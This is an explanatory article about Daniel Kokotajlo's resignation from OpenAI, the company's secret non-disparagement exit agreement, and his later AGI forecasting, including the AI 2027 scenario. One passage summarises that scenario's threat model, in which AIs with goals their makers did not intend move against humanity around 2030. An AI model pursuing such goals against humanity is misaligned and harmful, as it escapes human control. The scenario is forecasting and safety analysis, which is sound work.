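# Daniel Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI: leaving a frontier AI lab to forecast and speak publicly

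## Why Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo is a researcher who forecasts how artificial intelligence will develop and affect the world. He worked in the governance division of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2022 until April 2024, when he resigned because he no longer trusted the company to handle the technology it was trying to build. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI, and he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, and in September 2026 he testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate. His case is relevant to anyone who thinks AI is dangerous, has the skills to work on it, and is deciding whether to join the companies that build it or press them from outside.

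OpenAI is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, as are Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a human can. Definitions of AGI vary, which matters to anyone forecasting when it will arrive. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) gives the company's definition as autonomous systems that can do the most economically valuable jobs people now do, while TIME quotes a looser one from OpenAI, systems "generally smarter than humans". Superintelligence is further off. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, used the word for AI that beats the best humans at everything and is faster and cheaper.

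### A forecaster inside the company

Kokotajlo came to AI from philosophy. He earned a bachelor's degree at Notre Dame in 2014 and a master's at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2017, where he stayed for doctoral study. He also worked for AI safety organisations and published a blog post imagining the years up to 2026 before OpenAI hired him.

A governance researcher at a lab works out how people should make decisions about AI models, including what the company should test before a release, what it should promise in public, and what governments should require. OpenAI asked Kokotajlo to forecast AI progress, which broadly means using trends in computing power, investment and model performance to estimate how likely developments are by particular dates. A lab can use these forecasts to plan. Safety research has time to mature if AGI is twenty-five years away, but if it is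 three years away, the company will have to rely on something close to its current methods.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that "as of 2022", the year he joined, there was also a plan for what the governance work would lead to. OpenAI and others in the industry would evaluate the long-term risks of AGI, the companies would voluntarily commit to certain responses if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and lawmakers would then use those commitments as a template for regulation. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to put safety requirements on the most powerful models, in August 2024, he called it in some sense a betrayal of that plan. He had left four months earlier, so OpenAI's opposition cannot have been a reason he resigned, but his reaction suggests what he had expected of the company when he joined.

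### What he believed when he left

In his job before OpenAI, Kokotajlo had predicted that AGI might arrive around 2050, but he moved the date earlier as he watched AI models improve. By June 2024, he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50% and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald also carried. The 70% estimate had no deadline, so multiplying the two doesn't give his estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2027. He has since revised his dates.

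Kokotajlo feared extinction, but he also told TIME that such systems would concentrate power in the hands of whoever controlled them. This second fear applies even if the AI stays under human control, and it helps to explain why he wanted, in the words the NZ Herald printed, a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" instead of a few private companies racing each other in secret.

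Many experts thought all this was badly wrong. Goldman names Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and Meta's then chief scientist Yann LeCun among those who considered the threat overhyped and AGI still decades away. The speed of progress since then has been closer to Kokotajlo's view than to theirs. By September 2026, as Kokotajlo told the Senate, AIs were writing almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Fast progress doesn't show that the 70% estimate was right, since it could lead to a good outcome or a terrible one.

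The numbers matter here mainly because they affect how careful a company must be to satisfy someone who believes them. Being more careful than the usual technology firm is not enough, because the company has about three years to prepare for a danger that is more likely than not to end in disaster.

### What he tried and what he saw

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI hoping that it would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable. In a public statement in June 2024, he wrote that the company never made this pivot. The NZ Herald reported that in 2023 he urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "pivot to safety", which meant putting more effort into preventing harm from AI rather than rushing to build better models. Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree, but that not much changed.

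This is one man's account of a conversation, but OpenAI did take a step that year that looked like a pivot. In July 2023 it promised a new "superalignment" team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. The promise may have been worth less than it seemed. Labs add computing power so quickly that a fifth of the 2023 stock could be a small share of the total by 2027. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. As an executive, Leike had a far better view of the budget than a governance researcher did, so his complaint is stronger evidence than another report of the same rumour would be.

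Kokotajlo's other main grievance was that safety review protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest partner, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board. Under the process Microsoft has described, the two companies set capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release. As an example of the problem, Kokotajlo told the Times that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. The board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users and, he said, did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

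Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first denied this, saying in the same NZ Herald report that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. If the denial had been true, the example would have been wrong, because there would have been no OpenAI model in India for the board to approve. After the report appeared, Shaw reversed the denial and acknowledged that Bing had run a small test using an early version of the model that became GPT-4.

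Semafor reported that Microsoft had tried its chatbot in India and had not disclosed this at first. Later reporting also supports Kokotajlo's claim that approval was missing. Windows Central relayed a Wall Street Journal account that Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without proper approval from the joint board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Journal reporter Keach Hagey, repeats this and adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. Both accounts probably come from the same reporting, which relies on insiders, and Kokotajlo himself was passing on what colleagues believed and what someone had told him. The evidence about the approval is therefore weaker than the evidence about the model, where Microsoft's own admission supports his colleagues' account.

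Hagey also reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that the director Helen Toner later learned it had approved only one. This is some evidence against the idea that the committee was a rubber stamp, but it is consistent with Kokotajlo's complaint that the safeguards seldom held anything up.

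In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, most of the staff protested, and Altman was back within days. Three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo had already begun to think about leaving, and he told Goldman that this "sort of sealed the deal". He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what could be published. Such limits matter to a forecaster because unpublished warnings can only influence people inside the company, and Kokotajlo had already tried warning Altman.

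### The reasons he gave

He resigned in April 2024. In an email to his team, quoted by the NZ Herald, he wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He added, "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," and said he feared that the company was rushing forward regardless and rationalising its actions. He wrote nearly the same thing on his page at LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes that page, where he doubted how OpenAI would behave "around the time of AGI". In June he repeated that he had lost confidence and described how the pivot never came. In August he and William Saunders, another former employee, added honesty to these concerns. The Decoder reported that their letter about the California bill said they had resigned because they "lost trust" that OpenAI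 would develop its AI safely, honestly and responsibly.

Kokotajlo testified to the Senate on 30 September 2026 that he had resigned partly because he lost confidence in the company and partly to be able to "speak more freely" about the industry and its direction. The second motive was very likely there from the start, although his early explanations were all about trust and speaking about the industry had become his profession by the time he testified. In 2024 he complained about the limits on publishing, and he gave up a claim to a great deal of money at the time rather than promise silence.

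Other employees left OpenAI around the same time. Saunders, a research engineer, left in February 2024, and Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", but Sutskever, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, did not give safety as a reason and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

### The decision as it stood in April 2024

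Kokotajlo had to judge how OpenAI would act as its models neared AGI. Staying made sense if the company was likely to shift resources to safety at that point, and if its reviews could hold back a dangerous release. It also made sense if his forecasts were influencing senior people's decisions, or might do so once the danger was clearer. Short timelines strengthen the case for staying, because a worried employee who has colleagues who know him and access to unreleased models becomes more valuable as the critical period approaches.

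Leaving made sense if someone of his rank could no longer persuade the company to change direction, or if he could do more good by talking to people outside it. The same short timeline also favours leaving. With an even chance of AGI within three years, another year spent waiting for OpenAI to change would use up about a third of the time left to warn anyone else.

Kokotajlo knew some of the relevant facts first-hand. He had put the request to Altman himself and could watch what followed, and he could see how hard it had become for colleagues to publish. He knew about the safety reviews partly at second hand, as the Bing story illustrates. He knew very little about what happened among the company's leaders. He told Goldman that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes, and that it merely felt as though Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had been "consolidating power"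 since the board crisis. He might not have had reliable information even in a more senior post. In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had on multiple occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (Fortune, 2024). If she is right, even a director could not have relied on the official account of those processes.

Kokotajlo could not observe how OpenAI would act around the time of AGI or how it would have acted without him. He had to extrapolate the first from its conduct in 2022 and 2023, when the models were weaker and the stakes lower. That extrapolation could be too pessimistic if companies grow more careful as a danger becomes visible. He had expected this when he joined, but after two years of watching OpenAI he no longer did. He thinks he "probably made a positive difference" there and does not regret having joined, but his sense of having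 helped is weak evidence about what one more year would have achieved.

Kokotajlo's position could have biased his reading of the evidence toward either staying or leaving. He warned that the majority view and the incentives inside a lab shape what its staff consider reasonable, so companies conclude that their winning the race is good for humanity. An employee with equity and friends at the company has similar reasons to overestimate what he can accomplish by staying. But Kokotajlo put the chance of catastrophe at 70%, so he would see a broken promise where Ng or LeCun would see a company spending enough on a remote danger. Much of the disagreement over whether he was right to leave comes from disagreement about that probability. Looking back that August, he concluded that he should have left before the board crisis, when he first considered it.

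His wish to speak freely involved much less guesswork. While he worked at OpenAI, the company would have a say in what he published about it, whether or not it made the pivot he wanted. Resigning would end that, but he would still have to keep the company's secrets, and whether he could criticise OpenAI in public would depend on what he signed as he left.

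## The exit agreement: what refusing to sign put at risk

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise of silence, and those who refused risked losing pay they had already earned. Much of that pay was equity in the form of profit participation units, which give the holder a claim on future profits. Employees earn these units gradually, and units they have earned are called "vested". Technology workers generally treat vested equity like last month's salary, as something the company cannot take back.

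### How the agreement worked

Kelsey Piper (2024) described the terms in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, a report Vox published on 17 May, about a month after Kokotajlo resigned. OpenAI gave each departing employee a general release, a common document in which the signer gives up the right to bring legal claims against the employer, usually in return for some extra pay. OpenAI's version also contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred signers from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, even if the criticism was based on public information. Another clause required signers to keep the terms secret, so a former employee who merely admitted that the agreement existed was breaking it.

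Five days later Vox published a second report by Piper, along with many of the documents. One letter required departing employees with vested units to sign within 60 days to "retain such Units", so OpenAI was offering them nothing they hadn't already earned. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired that spring, has described a different offer. He was about to earn nearly $1 million of equity but did not yet own it, and by his account the company offered to let him have it if he signed and stayed silent. He also refused.

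In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had only a week to sign before the papers expired, rather than 60 days. When one asked for another week to review them, OpenAI insisted on the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative answered that not signing "could impact your equity". Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

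After one former employee declined the first version and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and said instead that it would exclude him from future tender offers. In a tender offer, a private company arranges for people who hold its equity to sell some of it. OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so tender offers were in practice the main way to turn units into cash. Someone excluded from all of them would still own the units but might never be able to sell them. OpenAI could also make this threat while truthfully saying that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

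The incorporation documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity also allowed management to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, and gave it absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. Even a departing employee who signed the exit agreement therefore relied on OpenAI's goodwill until they sold their units.

How much a signer gave up depends on how one reads the release. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on LessWrong, quotes its main clauses. The release barred "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and made the signer liable for all the damages the company might suffer from a breach, which could exceed everything the signer owned. It also banned interference with OpenAI's investors, suppliers and staff, which the post interpreted as a ban on nearly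 anything that would hurt the business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, thought this part only stopped people from stealing the company's business relationships. His narrower reading is perhaps more natural, but a critic could only be sure of it after winning a lawsuit.

The non-disparagement clause was separate from the confidentiality agreement that Kokotajlo had signed when he joined. A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), is a promise not to reveal non-public information learned at work, such as the test results of an unreleased model. The non-disparagement clause would have barred him from criticizing OpenAI even on the basis of public information, for example by calling its published safety policy reckless. In a LessWrong discussion that the user simeon_c began in May 2024, Kokotajlo explained that he still had confidentiality obligations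 and was "not completely free to speak", but that he had taken on no new ones when he left.

### The size of the stake

Kokotajlo put the value of his vested units at roughly $1.7 million, according to the NZ Herald. In the LessWrong discussion, he said it was unclear how to value them, but that they were probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that this was a share of the family's wealth with the units included, so giving them up was like giving up $85 and having $15 left.

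If $1.7 million in equity was 85% of the family's net worth, the total was about $2.0 million, and refusing to sign would have left them with about $0.3 million. TIME put the equity at approximately $2 million, which at 85% implies a total of about $2.35 million and a remainder of about $0.35 million. Both calculations are rough because he said "at least" 85% and the equity had no public market price. He also said the family was doing fine, and later added that OpenAI had paid him very well.

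The stake would be worth far more today. Vox reported that OpenAI was worth about $80 billion in May 2024. A sale of employees' shares in August 2026 valued it at $852 billion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. If the $1.7 million reflected the earlier valuation, and the units had risen in line with the company, they would now be worth about 10.65 times as much, or $18 million before tax. That estimate is too high because issuing new shares to investors and staff reduces the fraction of the company that each existing holder owns. With an illustrative dilution of 30%, the stake would be worth nearly $13 million. Both estimates assume that he sold nothing.

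OpenAI has since sought a higher valuation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts the target at $1.25 trillion, down from at least $1.4 trillion in September because investors had shown less interest than the company expected. OpenAI had not completed that funding round at the start of December, so the earlier $852 billion figure is the better basis for an estimate.

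Kokotajlo couldn't have known these numbers in April 2024, but he had more reason than most people to expect a rise. He thought OpenAI might build AGI within three years, which should make it worth more than a company that might need thirty, so by his forecast the units were probably underpriced. But they were also less useful to him than to someone who expected a normal future, because he thought a catastrophe was likely and would have wanted any money he donated to be spent before it was too late.

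### Sign, sign and speak, or refuse

Kokotajlo had three realistic choices. He could sign, keep the equity and give the money to AI safety work; sign and criticise OpenAI anyway, betting that the company wouldn't sue; or refuse and expect to lose the equity. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez on 9 September 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit that produces a podcast, he said he had been "very tempted to just take the money".

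Kokotajlo had good reasons to sign and donate the money. His family would have been comfortable either way, so refusing mostly put at risk what he could give away. Safety research could have used the $1.7 million, and he did not yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI. But he could not have given the units away on the day he signed. Beth Barnes, another former employee, wrote in the discussion of the LessWrong post that OpenAI had not let her donate her equity, put it in a charitable fund or give it to a colleague. He would have had to wait for a tender offer and sell the units first. CNBC reported that former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity in at least two tender offers, a limit just high enough to cover his units.

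The second choice, signing and then speaking, looked legally safer than it may have seemed to someone with a week to decide. Barnes later got legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, and Hilton argued that suing a critic would have made OpenAI look extremely bad. Kokotajlo also thought the company probably wouldn't sue him or take all his equity. But he would still have risked a lawsuit with no upper limit on damages, and OpenAI could have quietly excluded him from the next sale without going to court. He would also have been breaking a promise. Barnes said she wanted a reputation for keeping the agreements she signed, partly so that labs would trust her with confidential information.

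Kokotajlo refused to sign. He told OpenAI that he did not think the policy was ethical, and the company accepted his answer. He and his wife had decided together, and he told Rodriguez that in the end they felt they "should just take a stand here". He asked her to imagine leaving a company because you think it is on a path to ruin itself and the world, and then receiving paperwork that forbids you to criticise it. He said that to someone who believed that, standing up to the demand felt more important than donating the money. In May 2024 he wrote "idk whether the sacrifice was worth it" and admitted to being a bit scared of media attention. More than a year later he said he still didn't know if it had been the right call.

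### Was speech worth more than the donations?

The LessWrong discussion began with simeon_c suggesting that people who fund AI safety give Kokotajlo some money or recognition, both to reward him and to encourage the next person in his position. Another commenter then asked whether his freedom to speak was worth more than the good his extra wealth could have done.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, would have been "very surprised" if refusing to sign had not been worth it. He argued that anyone who had signed an NDA with a major AI company, and especially a non-disparagement agreement, should probably not hold a leadership or policy position in AI safety. Kokotajlo had a good chance of doing such work, and few people were suited to it. On this view, signing to keep the money would have meant giving up that career as well as the right to make particular criticisms. It would also have been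 easier for a funder to replace the $1.7 million than for the field to find another former insider whom the public had reason to trust.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, strongly disagreed about NDAs. He had signed OpenAI's at least three times, when he worked there for a month, attended an event and gave a talk, and he could still discuss anything he had learned elsewhere. He considered non-disparagement agreements much worse. He thought someone who had signed a secret one should probably not hold a job in which people might take silence about a company as a good sign.

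Habryka then narrowed his claim. He accepted agreements that protect specific information, but objected to those that signers must keep secret or that are so broad that signers can say almost nothing about the company. He and Shlegeris now largely agreed about the agreement Kokotajlo had refused, since it was both secret and a non-disparagement agreement. They still differed over ordinary NDAs. Shlegeris went by the wording of his own, while another commenter warned that in practice people find the legal limits unclear and end up sharing almost nothing. Both can be right, because how much people share under the same wording depends on how confident they are about its limits.

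Hilton countered Habryka's reasoning by arguing that people who evaluate AI models or advise governments usually avoid attacking particular companies anyway, because they want to look impartial, so a non-disparagement clause might hardly change what they say. He later conceded that this had come across too strongly, and called it highly inappropriate for OpenAI to have issued the agreements so widely and in secret. His critics replied that the clause matters most in the rare cases when an evaluator needs to condemn a company. If the evaluator's verdict is mild, outsiders can't tell whether the clause influenced it.

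Sceptics also doubted that Kokotajlo had much left to say. One LessWrong commenter thought that he had shared little about safety that the world needed to know, and that most of the criticism OpenAI then faced concerned the exit agreement itself. This was a fair description of May 2024, but it undervalues the disclosure. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and those who had could not even admit it. Because Kokotajlo had refused, he could speak about the agreement, and this helped everyone else who had to choose between their equity and their freedom to speak.

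### OpenAI's reversal

After Piper's first article, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said that he hadn't known about it and that OpenAI had never used it. He said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" in the job. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

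Piper's second report made this hard to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, including the clauses on taking back equity, on 10 April 2023. Kwon had signed a letter that stated the 60-day threat in one plain sentence, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he lied, because chief executives do sign long documents they haven't read. Kwon's position is weaker, because his letter was short and the threat was its point. Piper also found similar language in papers from 29 April 2024, after the team had, by Kwon's account, noticed the problem.

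Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to a competitor, Anthropic, later made a stronger accusation. He said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about company practices and how involved he was in them, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov made the declaration in support of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

By 22 May 2024 OpenAI had promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers, not to take away anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and to release former employees from the clause unless it was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Kokotajlo kept his equity despite refusing to sign. Piper's first article had said he gave it up, and he believed at the time that he had.

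The release was less uniform than the announcement suggested. Some former employees received an email stating that OpenAI was "releasing" them from the non-disparagement provision. Others were told that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which left the obligation in place and allowed OpenAI to change its mind. Barnes received both kinds of wording for different documents, and noted that her original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, realised that although he was now free to criticise the company, he might still have to hide that he had ever been barred from doing so. He asked for permission to mention it, and OpenAI agreed.

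The LessWrong post suggested that OpenAI may have failed to release many former employees, because only five had publicly reported their release when it appeared. Piper was confident that OpenAI hadn't skipped them. About half a dozen people she had spoken to before the change all told her later that they had been released, and many others confirmed the same. The exceptions she knew of were people with mutual agreements, including Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders, and some who had left before 2019 and had to ask to be released. Her evidence is better than the count of public statements, since most people have little reason to announce that they are now free to criticize a former employer.

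OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Former employees took part in later sales, including one of about $6.6 billion in October 2025, reported in RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*, and the sale of about $7 billion in August 2026. OpenAI evidently did not exclude former employees as a group, though the sale totals can't rule out that it excluded a particular critic.

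OpenAI's exit terms are hard to compare with those at other labs, because labs don't generally publish them and a worker may not see them until the last day. When LessWrong users discussed similar agreements at Anthropic in 2024, one employee there said they had checked their own contract and found nothing similar. Someone pointed out that OpenAI's current staff would have found nothing in their contracts either, because the clause was in the release that people signed on leaving. A job candidate in 2026 would therefore need to ask for the exit papers as well as the employment contract to know what terms they would face on leaving.

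### What else keeps researchers quiet

Barnes had signed the agreement and gone on to assess the labs as the founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She wrote that fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. She had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and it hadn't occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. Yet she and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of labs with more than a few trusted people.

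She blamed three other pressures. The first was confidentiality agreements, which cover any criticism based on what someone saw inside, so the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. The second was a lab's informal power. A lab can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against them, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. The third was that many researchers want to be neutral experts, not campaigners.

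This is only Barnes's experience, and METR needed the labs' cooperation, so informal pressure would affect her more than someone who had cut ties with them. A person whose savings were mostly in unsold units might also have worried more about the clause than she did. Still, her account helps explain why OpenAI could do little to end the silence by changing its exit papers.

Kokotajlo had secured the freedom to forecast from public evidence and to name OpenAI when he thought it was acting dangerously. Confidentiality still restricted him, so he could not use unpublished results to support a warning. He no longer needed the company's cooperation for his work, and he was willing to take a public side, although he still had friends there.

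## Forecasting and testifying from outside

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo finished something he had started before the company hired him. In August 2021, posting as kokotajlod (2021), he published *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, a scenario forecast that told a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future. His method was to write a history of 2022, assume it happened, write a history of 2023 on that basis, and repeat. He stopped at 2026 to get feedback and said he would keep going until the story reached something like extinction or utopia.

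The sequel did not appear while Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, a blogger who later helped write it, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the job limited how far Kokotajlo could speculate in public. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he still gave dates for AGI while employed there, and work on the sequel's first draft began in January 2024, three months before he resigned. A detailed story in which a leading lab loses control of its own models is more likely to embarrass an employer than a date is, so it is much harder for an employee to publish, especially if communications staff have a say in the decision.

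The 2021 post had earned him an audience. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) credits it with predicting models that reason by writing out intermediate steps, the use of more computing power on each answer, sweeping limits on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander also lists errors. The post predicted two events too late. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted. The expected rise in AI propaganda never came. These assessments come from Kokotajlo and a collaborator, but anyone can check them against the dated post.

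### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo registered the AI Futures Project as a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in October 2024. He wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. They published it on 3 April 2025.

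Kokotajlo and his co-authors used the method he had used in 2021, with more help. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises (wargames with people playing the labs and governments), and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing one ending, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point.

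Some of the numbers are guesses. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they estimated how fast superintelligent AI would rebuild the economy by starting from the conversion of American industry in the Second World War and supposing that superintelligence could manage such a change perhaps five times faster. Their reason was that the best human industrialists are already much faster than good ones, which suggests that people are not close to any natural limit. That is a reason to expect a faster change, but it gives little support for the specific figure of five.

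In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and each improvement helps produce the next, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. AI surpasses human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The US government tightens its ties with the AI companies, China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety because they are racing. Most of the economy is automated by about 2029. If the AIs have goals their makers did not intend, they could move against humanity as early as 2030. If they are obedient, a few dozen executives and officials hold most of the power.

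About a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance reportedly read the scenario. Many readers mistook it for a confident prediction. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Each added detail lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, that chance is only 11%. Alexander suggested treating the scenario's speed as roughly an 80th-percentile case, faster than most of the futures the team expected.

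### How his dates moved

The year in the title of AI 2027 was a modal year, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. A median year is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail. For example, someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 17% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and less in each later year has a modal year of 2027 and a median of 2029. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when AI 2027 came out.

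His median then moved to the end of 2029 by August 2025, and in November he said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". By January 2026 it was December 2030. Several newspapers reported that he had pushed back his forecast of an apocalypse, but they compared his old modal year with new medians or with a model run on Lifland's assumptions. His median had moved later by roughly two and a half years in nine months, which is still a large revision.

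In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved its median AGI forecasts back toward the present by about a year and a half because coding agents had improved faster than expected. The project counts AI as AGI only when it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The largest recent change is in the forecast for AI research automation, meaning AI systems that carry out all of AI research and development, not only the coding. Kokotajlo told the Senate on 30 September 2026 that his guess was a 50% chance of this by the end of 2028. Six weeks later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), a post he co-wrote, put it in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. The main influence on the new forecast was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

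On 27 November Kokotajlo discussed these dates with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcast host, Patel (2026), summarised their main disagreement as the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil himself said "10-20%" over the next three years, so his window was also slightly longer. Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027". In his introduction, Patel says Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, which is a stronger claim.

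Kokotajlo and Erdil differ over whether better software alone can sustain the explosion. In that scenario, a lab's AIs find more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, which produces still better AIs. Erdil doubts that this loop would run long enough to fit, say, ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thinks progress would more likely than not accelerate a lot, and that present weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than people need, would then disappear fairly quickly. Both agree that even Erdil's number is high enough to require a serious plan.

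The team gives dates for superintelligence mostly within its scenarios. In its second scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. The forecasts in the table are Kokotajlo's unless otherwise noted.

| Target | Forecast made | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | Modal year 2027, median 2028 | AI Futures Project |
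| AGI | August 2025 | Median end of 2029 | AI Futures Project |
| AGI | November 2025 | Median around 2030 | AI Futures Project |
| AGI | January 2026 | Median December 2030 | AI Futures Project |
| AGI | April 2026 | Median about 1.5 years sooner | AI Futures Project |
| AGI | 10 November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 (whole team) | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI research automation | August 2026 | 50% before 2029 | Lifland and colleagues |
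| AI research automation | 30 September 2026 | About 50% by the end of 2028 | Kokotajlo |
| AI research automation | 10 November 2026 | Likely in 2027 (whole team) | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI research automation | 27 November 2026 | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Patel |
| Superintelligence | April 2025 | Early 2028, as a date in the story | Astral Codex Ten |
| Superintelligence | July 2026 | 2030 without government action, as a date in the story | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
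| Intelligence explosion yielding AIs better than any human expert | 27 November 2026 | Before 2029: over 50%; Erdil about 20% | Patel |

### How AI 2027 has held up

In February 2026 the team graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). It found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. One of the worst misses was on a test of fixing real software bugs, where the team had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly beat the predicted $18 billion.

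By August they had raised the estimate to 70–90%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also identified a prediction that had clearly missed. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 and puts enormous resources into computing power, but they saw no sign of this.

The 65% average can hide what matters most, which is how much AI has sped up AI research. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that by the team's own estimate this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. The 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The team answered that the labs' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue is a fair sign that customers find the models useful, but it is an indirect way to measure research.

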